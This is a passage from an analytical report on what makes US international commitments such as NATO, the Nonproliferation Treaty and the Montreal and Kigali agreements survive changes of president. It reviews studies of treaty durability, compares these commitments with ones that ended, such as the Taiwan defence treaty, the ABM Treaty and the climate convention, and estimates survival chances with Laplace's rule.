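American companies could lose sales if the US money did not return, because developing countries often buy American products when they use the fund to replace their cooling equipment. Kevin Fay, then the Alliance's executive director, told Schonhardt in 2025 that US support for the international process helped promote American technology and jobs abroad. The industry had won the statute and the treaty by promising access to those customers, but it could not persuade Congress to keep contributing to the fund.

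## What statistical studies find about treaty form and changes of leader

Four of the five surviving commitments are Article II treaties or, in Kigali's case, an amendment to one. Treaty form may protect a commitment, but a list of survivors cannot show this because it leaves out the treaties that ended. Several researchers have studied much larger samples, some comparing treaties with other kinds of agreement and others examining whether countries drop their commitments when a new leader takes office.

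### How long treaties and executive agreements last

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) followed 7,966 international agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. His source was *Treaties in Force*, a State Department list that includes executive agreements as well as treaties. He counted an agreement as ended if it appeared in one edition of the list but not in the next.

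He could not average how long the agreements lasted, because many were still in force when his data ended in 2012. An agreement signed in 2010 had lasted about two years by then, but its full lifespan was unknown. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an agreement still in force (or a patient still alive) will not survive the next year. The 2010 agreement counts towards the estimate for two years and then leaves the calculation.

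Nyarko compared the yearly risk of ending for treaties and executive agreements, adjusting for the president, the subject, the partner country and the degree of divided government. The coefficient for treaties was −1.18, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two risks, so the risk for treaties was about 0.31 (e^−1.18) times that for executive agreements. If 50 of every 1,000 executive agreements in force ended in a given year, the model would predict that about 15 of every 1,000 comparable treaties would end. In an illustration based on the model, 15% of treaties end within the period, compared with 50% of executive agreements.

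That is a large gap, but it reflects endings of every kind. The study counts an agreement as ended when it disappears from the list, whether it expired, a newer one replaced it or a president withdrew from it. The gap therefore cannot show how much safer a treaty is from a hostile new president, which is the danger that matters for the five commitments.

The sample also includes few of the commitments covered in this report. Only the Montreal Protocol falls within the period studied. NATO and the Nonproliferation Treaty are older, Kigali is newer, and the nuclear umbrella is a political commitment, so it would not be on a list of binding agreements. The comparison is weakest for defence, because only about 1% of the defence agreements were treaties. The main US defence treaties date from 1949 to 1960, and presidents have since made nearly all defence arrangements as executive agreements.

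### Why treaties might last longer

One explanation is that choosing a treaty signals serious intent. Persuading two-thirds of the Senate takes a president time and favours, and the attempt may fail. A president who did not expect the country to keep a promise would have little reason to try, so foreign governments can treat the choice of a treaty as evidence of intent. Allies have at times asked the United States to turn long-standing executive agreements into treaties, which suggests that they see treaties this way.

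The other explanation is selection. The two-thirds rule blocks agreements that one party strongly opposes, and presidents rarely submit those they expect the Senate to reject. The treaties that get through would then last because both parties supported them from the start, and they might have lasted just as long if they had been made as executive agreements.

If treaties last because of the signal, a president can make a promise more durable by sending it to the Senate, but if they last because of selection, the vote only reflects existing support. Separating the two explanations would require agreements that were equally popular in Congress, some of which became treaties by chance. Nyarko adjusted for which parties held power but had no measure of how much legislators liked each agreement.

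Nyarko's results weakly suggest that a two-thirds Senate vote may not be essential to an agreement's durability. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, notes that executive agreements Congress approves after negotiation may last about as long as treaties, while those it authorises in advance tend to end sooner. The common feature of long-lived agreements may therefore be that legislators voted on the actual text. But Congress has approved too few agreements this way to support much confidence.

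Cohen also raises the possibility that presidents may send the Senate agreements whose defeat they could accept. The Obama administration submitted the UN disability convention as a treaty and presented it as a restatement of existing US law. It did not risk a Senate vote on the Paris Agreement or the Iran nuclear deal, both of which it wanted more. If this pattern is common, some treaties last because they require little change from the United States. The Nonproliferation Treaty, which mostly restrains other countries, would fit that description better than the Montreal Protocol, which ended an American industry's main product line.

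Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues that treaties that pass with little struggle are fragile because they lack an organised group that fought for them and would fight to keep them. His example of a resilient commitment is the world trade system, which Americans argued over bitterly while it was being negotiated. He counts the first US investment treaties among those that passed easily, and speculates that they later helped make two large trade deals politically vulnerable.

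The UN climate convention, which met no opposition in the Senate, supports his view. But the Senate also approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, and that agreement has lasted. Reagan administration officials had argued over it and chemical companies had lobbied before the vote, so a lopsided vote can follow a serious dispute.

### Agreements designed to expire

Koremenos (2019) objected in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Nyarko had left out the most important influence on how long an agreement lasts, which is how long the parties meant it to last. Her theory is that governments prefer a fixed term when they cannot predict how the gains from cooperation will shift, because they can commit fully for that term and renegotiate when they know more. The Nonproliferation Treaty's original 25-year term is one of her cases.

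Her simplest example is food aid. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States and Taiwan made four agreements under which American farmers sold surplus crops. The first covered cotton, dairy products, tobacco and inedible tallow. Later ones dropped some of these goods and changed the quantities to suit the market. Nyarko's method would count these as four executive agreements that ended in quick succession, although the two governments had cooperated for a decade. Agreements of this kind make up a significant part of his data.

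A fixed term can also make an agreement possible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but African producers, whose output was growing fast, refused to accept those shares permanently. A limited term let both sides sign. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The United States joined because it feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin Latin American economies during the Cold War, and it probably would not have done so for an indefinite period. When the Cold War ended, it no longer needed the arrangement. Koremenos compares this to a patient who stops going to hospital once a broken limb has healed.

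She tested the theory on 234 agreements drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004. One team of coders judged what problems each agreement faced and a separate team recorded its terms, so that neither would influence the other. The United States took part in 76 of the agreements. Among these, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed term. Both differences were statistically significant despite the small sample.

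Koremenos also doubts that a long commitment necessarily requires a country to change much. The 1962 coffee agreement, which was a treaty, obliged the United States to help police a cartel, against its usual free-market principles. The convention against racial discrimination has no end date but required much less change from the United States. The State Department's list still includes the convention but no longer includes the coffee agreement.

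Nyarko counted expiry as an ending because the parties choose how long an agreement lasts. A government that doubts it will want to keep a promise can ask for a short term or an easy way out. If researchers excluded every agreement that expired on schedule, those made most cautiously would look perfectly reliable, because nobody had to break them.

This is a fair defence of his measure, but it does not account for the food aid example, in which both governments wanted to continue and kept signing new agreements. A better test would count each series of agreements as one commitment that ends only when nobody renews it. Koremenos did not run that test or add intended duration to Nyarko's model, so the gap between treaties and executive agreements could be slightly or much smaller than Nyarko found.

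Her objection is weaker for the five commitments, none of which now has an end date. It matters more to anyone designing a new one. In a field that changes quickly, an agreement that both parties in Washington renew every five years might last longer than a permanent one that soon becomes obsolete. However, each renewal gives opponents a chance to end the agreement by doing nothing.

### Does approval by both houses make leaving harder?

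In 2008, before Nyarko's study, Hathaway argued that a president would generally find it harder to withdraw unilaterally from a congressional-executive agreement than from an Article II treaty. She recognised that the Senate's higher voting threshold might seem to make treaties more politically durable, but saw little reason to keep using them when an ordinary statute could achieve most of the same things.

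Nyarko's finding does not directly contradict Hathaway's claim, though it appears to. Her claim is about who has the legal power to leave an agreement, while he measured how long agreements stayed on a list. His data also did not separate agreements that rested on a statute from those a president made alone. The agreements closest to what Hathaway had in mind are those Congress approves after negotiation, and these may last about as long as treaties.

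One weakness in her claim is that about 70% of the agreements in the UN sample contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a country leave lawfully whatever procedure it used to join. A statute protects an agreement from the president only if it limits withdrawal and the courts uphold those limits. Congress wrote no such limits for NAFTA. Congress can also try to restrict withdrawal from a treaty, as it did in section 1250A, so the exit rules may matter more than the form.

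### When a leader with different supporters takes office

Research on alliances comes closer to testing whether commitments survive a change of leader. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between two countries from 1919 to 2001. They checked whether a country was more likely to break its alliances before their scheduled end when a new leader depended on different domestic groups than the previous leader had. Because they counted only early endings, Koremenos's objection does not apply to their results.

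Such changes were associated with broken alliances in countries that were not democracies, but in democracies they did not affect the probability that an alliance would end early. The study covers only alliances with two members, which excludes NATO but includes the type of treaty the US has with Japan and South Korea.

Democratic governments may achieve some of this steadiness on purpose. Mattes (2012), in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, compared defence pacts, which commit future leaders to close military cooperation, with looser pacts that only require members to consult. Using data from 1945 to 2003, she found that a government was more likely to choose a defence pact if it expected to lose power soon and its likely successors felt differently about the ally, provided the pact was not too burdensome. A strong commitment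 may therefore come from agreement between political parties, or from a government that does not trust its opponents to keep a weaker promise.

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the research to votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. Their data covered countries with more than 500,000 people for roughly a century up to 2018. New leaders with different supporters generally brought more change, but democracies changed their alliances, UN voting and sanctions less than other countries did. In an interview about the book, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) said that the United States used sanctions so consistently that the effect of new leaders appeared only when the researchers excluded the country from the data.

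They offer two reasons for this steadiness. First, a democratic leader needs the support of a large part of the population, about half the voters in the United States. Two successive presidents are therefore likely to share many supporters and have reason to appeal to the same centrist voters, whereas two military rulers could depend on entirely different groups of officers. Second, legislatures, courts and officials in a democracy can block or delay a change. In the interview, Mattes cites South Africa, whose courts ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval. In the United States, officials and legislators blocked Jimmy Carter's attempt to withdraw troops from South Korea, but courts have never stopped a president from leaving a treaty.

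Trade was the exception, because democracies were also more likely to change their trade policy when a leader with different supporters took office. Mattes notes that trade matters a great deal to voters and clearly divides those who gain from those who lose. The trade finding is compatible with Nzelibe's claim that the world trade system is resilient, because he was discussing whether the treaties last, while Leeds and Mattes measured changes in imports between pairs of countries. A country can keep its trade treaties while greatly changing how much it buys under them, which is formal survival with unsteady performance in the terms used for the five commitments.

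The trade result is also a reason not to rely on industry support alone. Industries fight hard for trade policies that help them, but their opponents fight hard too, and an election can change which side the president favours. Grocery chains beat manufacturers in much the same way when they won a delay of the HFC equipment deadlines in 2026.

### Keeping an alliance and fighting for it

*Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2004) argues that the length of an alliance mainly shows how much its members needed a formal agreement, rather than how reliable they are. Most voters do not find it worthwhile to follow foreign policy closely, so organised groups have more influence, and the groups that benefit change with each government. Other countries therefore have reason to distrust a democracy's informal promises. Because democracies gain the most from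 putting promises in writing, they would have many durable alliances even if they were no better than other states at keeping their word.

One study measured reliability by whether countries came to the aid of their allies, instead of by how long the alliances lasted. On this measure, democracies were less reliable than other countries.

The two sets of findings can both be correct, because a country can stay in an alliance for decades and still fail to fight when its ally is attacked. But records of intervention are a difficult test of reliability to interpret, because an aggressor who is sure that an ally will join the war usually does not attack. The wars that do occur therefore include an unusual number in which the aggressor already doubted that the ally would fight, while the most dependable promises seldom appear in the data because nobody challenged them.

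Later work suggests that democracy makes little difference to how reliable allies are. In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman found that democratic allies were no more reliable than others once their model also accounted for how states develop. Alliances formed during conflicts were especially unreliable. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler, 2023) attributed reliability to strategic circumstances and a country's opportunities to break its promise. It pointed out that Poland raised its military budget by 60% after Russia invaded Ukraine, even though Joe Biden had promised to defend every inch of NATO territory. Poland might have done so under any American president, given how close the war was.

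None of these studies singles out the United States. They give reason to expect that it will formally keep its alliances when a new party takes the White House, but much weaker reason to expect that it will fight to defend its allies. The nuclear umbrella depends mainly on the expectation that it will fight.

### Polarisation and the years after 2012

Leeds and Mattes's explanation for democratic steadiness assumes that presidents compete for some of the same voters. Mattes warned in 2023 that polarisation could undermine this, because a new president has less reason to continue the predecessor's policies if few voters remain in the middle. She was particularly concerned that hostility between the parties could become so strong that leaders undo their opponents' work even when their own supporters gain nothing from it. A government that weakens courts and legislatures would also remove some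 of the obstacles that have slowed change.

Mattes's evidence from Trump's first term was mostly reassuring. Trump criticised NATO but stayed in it, and Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. Despite the change of party, Biden kept much of Trump's trade policy, which Mattes attributes partly to both men competing for blue-collar voters.

Most of the data predate Trump's first term. Nyarko's end in 2012 because the State Department did not publish separate editions of its list for the next two years, so he could not tell when agreements ended. His data include three changes of the president's party, in 1993, 2001 and 2009. Three more followed in 2017, 2021 and 2025, when Trump took or left office. The 2009 alliance study's data end in 2001, and the 2022 book's data cover only the first two years of Trump's first term.

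Researchers cannot tell from older data whether treaties still outlast executive agreements when a president sets out to leave many commitments at once, as Trump did in January 2026. Adding those withdrawals to a survival model would not easily solve the problem, because the model gets most of its statistical power from thousands of agreements that end for largely separate reasons. Dozens of endings that follow from a single decision provide little more information than one would.

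If Mattes's fear about polarisation proves right, the commitments most at risk would be those that voters associate with one president or party. The Nonproliferation Treaty would be safer, because a Democratic president signed it and a Republican ratified it. The Kigali Amendment would be at greater risk because Democratic administrations both negotiated and ratified it, although Trump signed the law that implements it.

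## Comparing the survivors with similar commitments that ended

Four of the five surviving commitments are treaties. If four in five abandoned commitments were also treaties, treaty form would have made no difference to survival. Finding this out requires studying the abandoned commitments too, and drawing conclusions from the survivors alone is an error called survivorship bias.

Nyarko's large sample avoids this problem, but mixes routine expiries with deliberate exits. Another approach is to pair survivors with similar commitments that ended. A few pairs cannot measure how much a feature helps, because no two commitments differ in only one respect and anyone choosing the pairs already knows the outcomes. They can still disprove the claim that a feature was sufficient for survival, if a commitment had it and ended anyway, or that it was necessary, if a commitment lasted without it.

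### NATO and the defence treaty with Taiwan

The United States signed a defence treaty with the government on Taiwan in December 1954, and the Senate consented to it by 64 votes to 6 two months later. The treaty's promise of mutual defence was worded much like the one to South Korea. It had no end date, and either country could leave a year after giving notice. The United States kept troops, aircraft and, until 1974, nuclear weapons on the island.

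On paper, the defence treaty with Taiwan looked much like the promise to Europe, but the United States came to want help against the Soviet Union from Taiwan's enemy, China. Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972 to seek that help, and accepted the withdrawal of all American forces from Taiwan as an ultimate objective. The garrison shrank from several thousand to fewer than 1,000 by 1978. In return for full diplomatic relations, China demanded that the United States end its official ties with Taiwan, remove the remaining troops and end the defence treaty. Jimmy Carter agreed and announced the deal on 15 December 1978. The treaty ended on 1 January 1980.

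Taiwan had many supporters in Congress. In July 1978 the Senate had voted 94-0 for an amendment by Robert Dole, a Kansas Republican, and Richard Stone, a Florida Democrat, which asked the president to consult Congress before any change affecting the treaty. But the amendment was not binding, and Carter told congressional leaders he was ending the treaty a few hours before he told the public. Barry Goldwater's lawsuit challenging the decision then failed in the Supreme Court.

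Congress had more success with a statute. Carter sent Congress a bill that dealt mainly with trade, travel and other unofficial ties. Members of both parties thought the bill too weak on security and rewrote it. The resulting Taiwan Relations Act passed the House 339-50 and the Senate 85-4, and Carter signed it in April 1979. Under the act, the United States supplies Taiwan with arms for its defence, treats any use of force against the island as of "grave concern", and maintains the capacity to resist such force. The act also allowed a nonprofit organisation, the American Institute in Taiwan, to do the work of an embassy.

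The Taiwan Relations Act has lasted through seven changes of the president's party. The earlier defense treaty with Taiwan lasted through two and ended under the president who took office at the third. One reason for the difference is that a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress but cannot repeal a statute. The act also promises less, since it does not require the United States to fight for Taiwan, and China's growing power has given both parties more reason to keep it. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of legal form. It does show that Senate consent and near-unanimous sympathy in Congress were not enough to save the treaty once a president wanted a deal that required giving it up. No adversary is known to have offered a president anything comparable for leaving NATO.

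### The Montreal Protocol and the climate convention

The Montreal Protocol and the UN climate convention are a closer comparison, because the same president reviewed both at the same time. In February 2025 Donald Trump ordered his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to identify treaties and organisations that were "contrary to the interests of the United States", Scientific American reported. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum to leave the convention and 65 other bodies, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). He did not order the US to leave the Montreal Protocol or the Kigali Amendment.

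The memorandum instructed American officials but did not itself end any commitment. The United States remains a party until the formal notice it gave the United Nations takes effect on 27 February 2027, and Trump could cancel the notice before then. No other country has announced that it wants to leave.

The two treaties started out alike. Republican presidents signed both, the Senate approved both without opposition, and every country eventually joined. George H. W. Bush submitted the climate convention on 8 September 1992, and the Senate consented within a month. In his signing statement, Bush noted that the United States was the first industrialised nation to ratify. According to the Congressional Record's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), Mitch McConnell, a Kentucky Republican who later led the party in the Senate, praised Bush's "commitment to cost effective policies",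 which he said would preserve jobs.

The UN climate convention that the Senate approved required little. Countries had to report their emissions and adopt policies to limit them, and rich countries had a nonbinding aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000. When governments began negotiating binding limits, the Senate voted 95-0 in July 1997 against any agreement that exempted developing countries. Bill Clinton signed the resulting Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, had bound American companies to specific cuts from the beginning, so its supporters had already settled the argument over cost.

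The climate convention also lacked three of the Montreal Protocol's protections. Congress never passed a statute to carry it out, member countries do not restrict trade with countries outside it, and no American industry would lose a market if the United States left. Some companies preferred to stay in the wider climate system. In November 2024, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, urged Trump to keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. But none of Exxon's products depended on the agreement for sales, and a preference for stable policy gave the company little reason to start an expensive fight with a president.

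The United States had largely stopped taking part in the convention by the time Trump ordered the exit. It no longer reported its emissions, sent delegations or paid its share (about 22%) of the core budget, which the billionaire Michael Bloomberg and other donors promised to cover. Paul Watkinson, a veteran French negotiator, told Carbon Brief that a formal exit would not change what the United States was likely to do. Support in Congress now comes largely from one party. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) describes an 18-member House delegation that travelled to the November climate summit in Turkey to argue for renewed cooperation.

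The Kigali Amendment is an even more revealing comparison. It is a climate agreement that most voting Republican senators opposed, and it was little more than two years old when Trump returned to office. The climate convention had been in force for three decades and had passed without opposition, so age and early support in both parties did not decide which agreement survived. Kigali had a domestic statute, manufacturers with substitutes to sell, and a trade ban due in 2033. Obscurity may have helped too, since few voters have heard of Kigali, while many associate the climate convention with the Paris Agreement.

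### The Nonproliferation Treaty and the limits on missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 resembled the Nonproliferation Treaty in subject and legal form, and the Senate approved it 88-2. It tightly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither country could hope to survive a nuclear war it started. George W. Bush wanted to build such defences against North Korea and other small nuclear powers. He gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left six months later.

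The main difference is that the Nonproliferation Treaty chiefly limits other countries, while the ABM Treaty stopped the United States from building the missile defenses Bush wanted. Bush also had little to fear from leaving. Russia objected and abandoned an arms treaty that had never taken effect, but Vladimir Putin signed a new one with Bush in May 2002, before the withdrawal was complete. Missile manufacturers, the industry with the most at stake, had reason to welcome the withdrawal because they stood to gain contracts.

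### The AIDS programme that kept its money and lost its agency

The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) tests whether bipartisan support can protect a commitment that was never a treaty. George W. Bush announced it in January 2003, and Congress authorised it that year. Congress has since provided more than $130 billion, according to *The U.S. President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026), a guide from the American health research organisation KFF. The programme has paid for HIV treatment, testing and prevention in more than 50 countries and, by its own estimate, has saved 26 million lives. The Bush Institute, which Bush founded, says the programme has had continuous support for more than 20 years, across 12 Congresses.

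Congress renewed PEPFAR for five years at a time in 2008, 2013 and 2018. A dispute over abortion held up the next renewal. Some provisions lapsed for nearly six months, KFF notes, before Congress extended them in March 2024 for only a year. They expired again on 25 March 2025. PEPFAR itself is a permanent part of US law, so only eight time-limited provisions lapsed, and the programme can continue as long as Congress funds it.

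The executive branch did the most damage to PEPFAR. Early in his second term Trump froze foreign aid, which at first halted even the supply of HIV drugs. On 1 February 2025 his administration allowed treatment and testing to resume, along with some prevention for pregnant and breastfeeding women, but not preventive drugs for most other people. It then dissolved USAID, the aid agency that had handled 60% of what PEPFAR spent through American programmes abroad. KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2026) identified 379 global health awards that included HIV work and found that the administration had terminated 71% of them.

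Congress protected the budget much better than it protected the agency. In July 2025 it cancelled about $9 billion of spending at Trump's request, but only after the Senate removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR. Hannah Johnson of the Bush Institute saw this as a revival of support in both parties. Congress then provided $6 billion for 2026, much more than the administration had requested.

Funding for 2027 is still undecided. The Office of Management and Budget requested $5.1 billion for all global health work and an end to separate accounts for each disease. A House committee kept a separate line for HIV programmes but cut it by 8%, to $4.28 billion, according to KFF. The House passed its State Department spending bill in July and merged it with voter identification legislation, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 State Department spending bill passed by House* (2026). Save HIV Funding,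 a campaign for HIV programmes, said in its *Action Alert* (2026) on 24 November that the final decision could slip into early 2027.

In December 2026, PEPFAR still has a legal basis and most of its money, but its operation is much smaller. Between July and September 2025, about as many people were receiving HIV treatment as a year earlier, but fewer started treatment or took tests. According to KFF, respondents to a survey of almost 170 organisations that PEPFAR had funded reported that more than 1,700 service sites had closed entirely. Trump has not nominated anyone as coordinator, a post the law creates. The administration has added one large project, a plan to supply long-acting preventive injections to up to three million people by 2028.

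It also plans to hand the work over. Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day* counted 36 new health agreements with partner governments, under which the United States has committed more than $15 billion. Most of them run from 2026 to 2030 and reduce American funding as the partners pay more, according to Friends of the Global Fight (2026). Gradual handover is a defensible aim, but it could end much of the commitment without a vote to repeal it. *World AIDS Day* also reported that officials had published only three of the 24 months of programme data they had collected since 2025, which makes performance hard to judge.

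Bipartisan support protected PEPFAR's legislation and funding, which Congress votes on directly, but did much less to protect the staff and contracts that the executive branch manages. By contrast, the United States remains bound by the Montreal Protocol but has stopped paying into its Multilateral Fund.

### The commitments compared

The ratings below describe each commitment shortly before its most serious test, or today if it has not had one. They are judgments, and someone who did not know the outcomes might rate some commitments differently.

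| Commitment | Support in both parties | Benefit to US industry | Treaty form | Embedding | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO membership | Strong in Congress | Indirect | Yes | Strong | In force |
| Nuclear umbrella | Strong | Slight | No | Strong | In force |
| Nonproliferation Treaty | Strong | Mixed | Yes | Strong | In force |
| Montreal Protocol | Strong | Strong | Yes | Strong | In force, payments stopped |
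| Kigali Amendment | Partial | Strong | Yes | Strong | In force, payments stopped |
| Taiwan Relations Act | Strong | Some | No | Strong | In force |
| PEPFAR | Strong but declining | Slight | No | Strong, mostly in federal agencies | Law and funding remain, services cut |
| Taiwan defence treaty | Strong | Slight | Yes | Weak by 1978 | Ended in 1980 |
| Guarantee to New Zealand | Weak | None | Yes | Weak | Suspended in 1986 |
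| ABM Treaty | Divided by 2001 | None | Yes | Weak | Ended in 2002 |
| UN climate convention | Largely gone by 2025 | Slight | Yes | Weak | Ends in February 2027 |
| Paris Agreement | Mostly Democrats | Slight | No | Weak | Ended in 2020 and again in 2026 |

Treaty form was neither necessary nor sufficient for a commitment to survive. The nuclear umbrella and the Taiwan Relations Act lasted without it, while US commitments under the Taiwan treaty, the ABM Treaty and the climate convention ended despite it. This is consistent with Nyarko's finding that treaties outlast executive agreements on average, because treaties can last longer in ordinary years and still offer little protection against a president who wants to leave.

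Support in both parties was not sufficient either, since the commitment to Taiwan ended despite it. Some support in both may be necessary. The survivors all had a sizeable group of supporters in each party, whereas the US has left or rejoined the Paris Agreement, which lacked such support, with each change of president. A majority in each party is not required, because Kigali has lasted even though most Republican senators opposed it. How support is expressed also matters. Carter could ignore the Senate's 94-0 vote in 1978 without consequence, but the votes for the Taiwan Relations Act created a law that his successors had to work with.

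Industry benefit was clearly not necessary for the nuclear umbrella to survive, and probably not for the Nonproliferation Treaty. No commitment in the table that strongly benefited industry ended, but that is partly because of which commitments the table happens to include. Large exporters and farm groups campaigned for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries that Barack Obama's administration signed in 2016. Trump abandoned it in January 2017, on his first working day in office. The agreement had never taken effect, so companies stood to lose only future sales, but its fate is still a reason not to treat business support as sufficient.

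Embedding best distinguishes the survivors from the commitments that ended. Every survivor was deeply embedded, while the commitments that ended had little embedding by the time a president turned against them. PEPFAR falls in between and shows why embedding is not always enough. A president can dissolve an agency much more easily than Congress can repeal a law or companies can write off their factories.

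### Cheap promises, lasting interests and retaliation

A simpler explanation, that the United States keeps promises that demand little of it, fits only some of the cases. It fits the survival of the Nonproliferation Treaty and the end of the ABM Treaty. But Trump left the climate convention even though it demanded little, especially after the United States stopped doing what it required. The Montreal Protocol survived although it forced an industry to abandon a major product, and NATO survived although it has required a large US garrison for 75 years. A light burden may reduce the desire to leave, but it also means that few people will fight to stay.

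The idea that survivors serve a lasting national interest is harder to test, because people disagree about what the interest is and can always say after an exit that it must have disappeared. A narrower version is that commitments last as long as their original purpose. But NATO outlived the Soviet Union, so a commitment can survive the loss of its original purpose. A continuing purpose also doesn't guarantee survival, since the United States prepared to leave the climate convention while the climate kept warming. The treaty with Taiwan fits the theory better, because it was meant to contain communist China and American leaders gave it up when they wanted China's help.

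The threat of retaliation explains surprisingly well which commitments survived. If the United States left the Montreal Protocol, other members would have to restrict trade with it. NATO allies could close their bases to American forces. Countries that lost the nuclear umbrella could build their own weapons, and so could members of the Nonproliferation Treaty if it collapsed. But Taiwan and New Zealand had little to threaten, and the other members of the climate convention have no agreed penalty for leaving. The governments that depend on PEPFAR are among the least able to retaliate.

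Retaliation and embedding are hard to separate, though. American bases in Germany help embed NATO, but they also give the German government something to withhold because they stand on German soil. Trade restrictions work partly by giving American exporters a reason to lobby. It may be more useful to distinguish commitments whose end would harm Americans from those whose end would harm only foreigners. Ending PEPFAR would kill many people abroad but impose few losses on American voters.

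### What causes survival and what builds up over time

Embedding may appear to explain survival only because older commitments have had more time to become embedded. The Senate approved NATO without a permanent garrison or an integrated command, and both came later. If a commitment survives for some other reason, officials will still write plans around it, companies will sign contracts and soldiers will build bases.

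Treaty form and the original Senate vote avoid this problem because both are fixed at the beginning. Neither predicts well whether a commitment survived, which makes it more likely that survival depended on something the commitment acquired later.

Kigali is a better test of whether embedding helps a commitment survive, because it has had little time to accumulate protections. Congress passed its implementing statute almost two years before the Senate approved the amendment, and companies had already invested in new refrigerants. Kigali's survival therefore cannot have caused these protections, although shared support in Congress might have produced both the statute and the Senate vote.

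The United States removed most of its forces from Taiwan before it ended the treaty, which fits the view that embedding had made exit harder. But Nixon was already moving towards Beijing when the withdrawals began, so the same change in policy probably caused both. South Korea is evidence against the view, because the nuclear promise outlasted the nuclear weapons there. However, the troops stayed, and the embedding built up around them over 25 years had helped to defeat Carter's earlier plan to withdraw them.

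The most plausible account is that a commitment becomes embedded by surviving, and the embedding then helps it survive. While it is becoming embedded, it needs some other protection, such as a shared enemy for NATO or commercial gain for the Kigali Amendment. Congress can shorten this vulnerable period by passing a statute at the start.

### Ranking the four features

Embedding matters most to a commitment's survival, provided that much of it lies outside the president's control. Statutes, private investment and foreign bases meet that condition better than an agency that a president can close. Bipartisan support comes second. Legislators needed it to pass the Taiwan Relations Act, section 1250A on NATO and PEPFAR's budgets, though it did not save the Taiwan treaty.

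Industry benefit ranks third because it explains the two environmental agreements well but hardly explains the security commitments. It may deserve to rank above party support for agreements that regulate companies. Kigali had only partial Republican support, but powerful companies backed it. It has so far outlasted the climate convention, which began with full support but no such companies behind it.

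Treaty form comes last, though it can still be worth having because it binds the country under international law and signals serious intent to other governments. Of the eight treaty commitments in the table, four have ended, lapsed into suspension or received notice of withdrawal. That proportion has no statistical meaning, because the exits were chosen for the table because they were exits, but the four cases do show that approval by two-thirds of the Senate doesn't guarantee that a commitment will last.

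Four yes-or-no features give 16 possible combinations, too many for a dozen cases to cover. Adding more trade agreements could easily change the order of the middle two features. Treaty form's last place is more secure, because several presidents ended treaties on unrelated subjects.

### Estimating the chance of surviving the next change

A simple formula turns a record of survival into a probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in the eighteenth century to estimate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, given that it always had. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a commitment survives a change of party. Laplace's rule assumes at the start that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* survivals in a row, each value receives a weight of *p*ⁿ, because a high *p* makes such a run more likely. The estimate for the next change is the weighted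 average of *p*:

∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ⁺¹ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary survival and one imaginary failure to the record, so that a short run of luck never produces certainty.

| Commitment | Changes survived | Estimated chance at the next one |
|---|---|---|
| NATO membership | 11 | 12/13, or 92% |
| Nonproliferation Treaty | 8 | 9/10, or 90% |
| Montreal Protocol | 6 | 7/8, or 88% |
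| Kigali Amendment | 1 | 2/3, or 67% |
| UN climate convention, before 2025 | 5 | 6/7, or 86% |

The climate convention then failed, but one failure does not refute an estimate of 86%, which allows for a failure about one time in seven. Adding the Taiwan and ABM treaties because they ended would make the rule look worse, but it would repeat the original mistake of choosing cases by their outcome.

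The bigger problem is what counts as a trial. The climate convention also survived inauguration day in January 2025, but Trump gave notice of withdrawal 13 months later. A commitment has survived a change only once the new party has left the White House without ending it. By that stricter count, NATO has survived ten changes and Kigali none. NATO's estimate barely changes, to 11/12, but Kigali's falls to 1/2, which is the rule's starting assumption.

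Some changes of administration also threaten a commitment more than others. Dwight Eisenhower had been NATO's first military commander, so his arrival in 1953 posed little danger to the alliance. If a Democrat takes office in January 2029, the change will probably pose little threat to NATO or the Kigali Amendment, so their survival will be weak evidence of how they would fare under another hostile president.

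The trials are also not independent. The same man took office in 2017 and 2025, with more experience of government the second time. Growing hostility between the parties could lower every commitment's chances, while new statutes and bases could raise them. One president also decides whether to keep each of the five commitments. If their outcomes were independent, and the nuclear umbrella had the same chance as NATO, multiplying the five estimates would give about a 45% chance that all of them survive the next change. If their outcomes were instead as closely linked as the estimates allow, the chance would be 67%, the same as for Kigali alone.

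The estimated chance of survival is lower if we count only the changes that brought in a president hostile to the commitment. NATO has faced two, in 2017 and 2025. If Trump's unfinished second term counts as a survival, Laplace's rule gives NATO a 3/4 chance of surviving the next one. Before 2025, the climate convention had also survived two such presidents: George W. Bush, who rejected Kyoto, and Trump, who left the Paris Agreement in his first term. Its estimate at that point was also 3/4.

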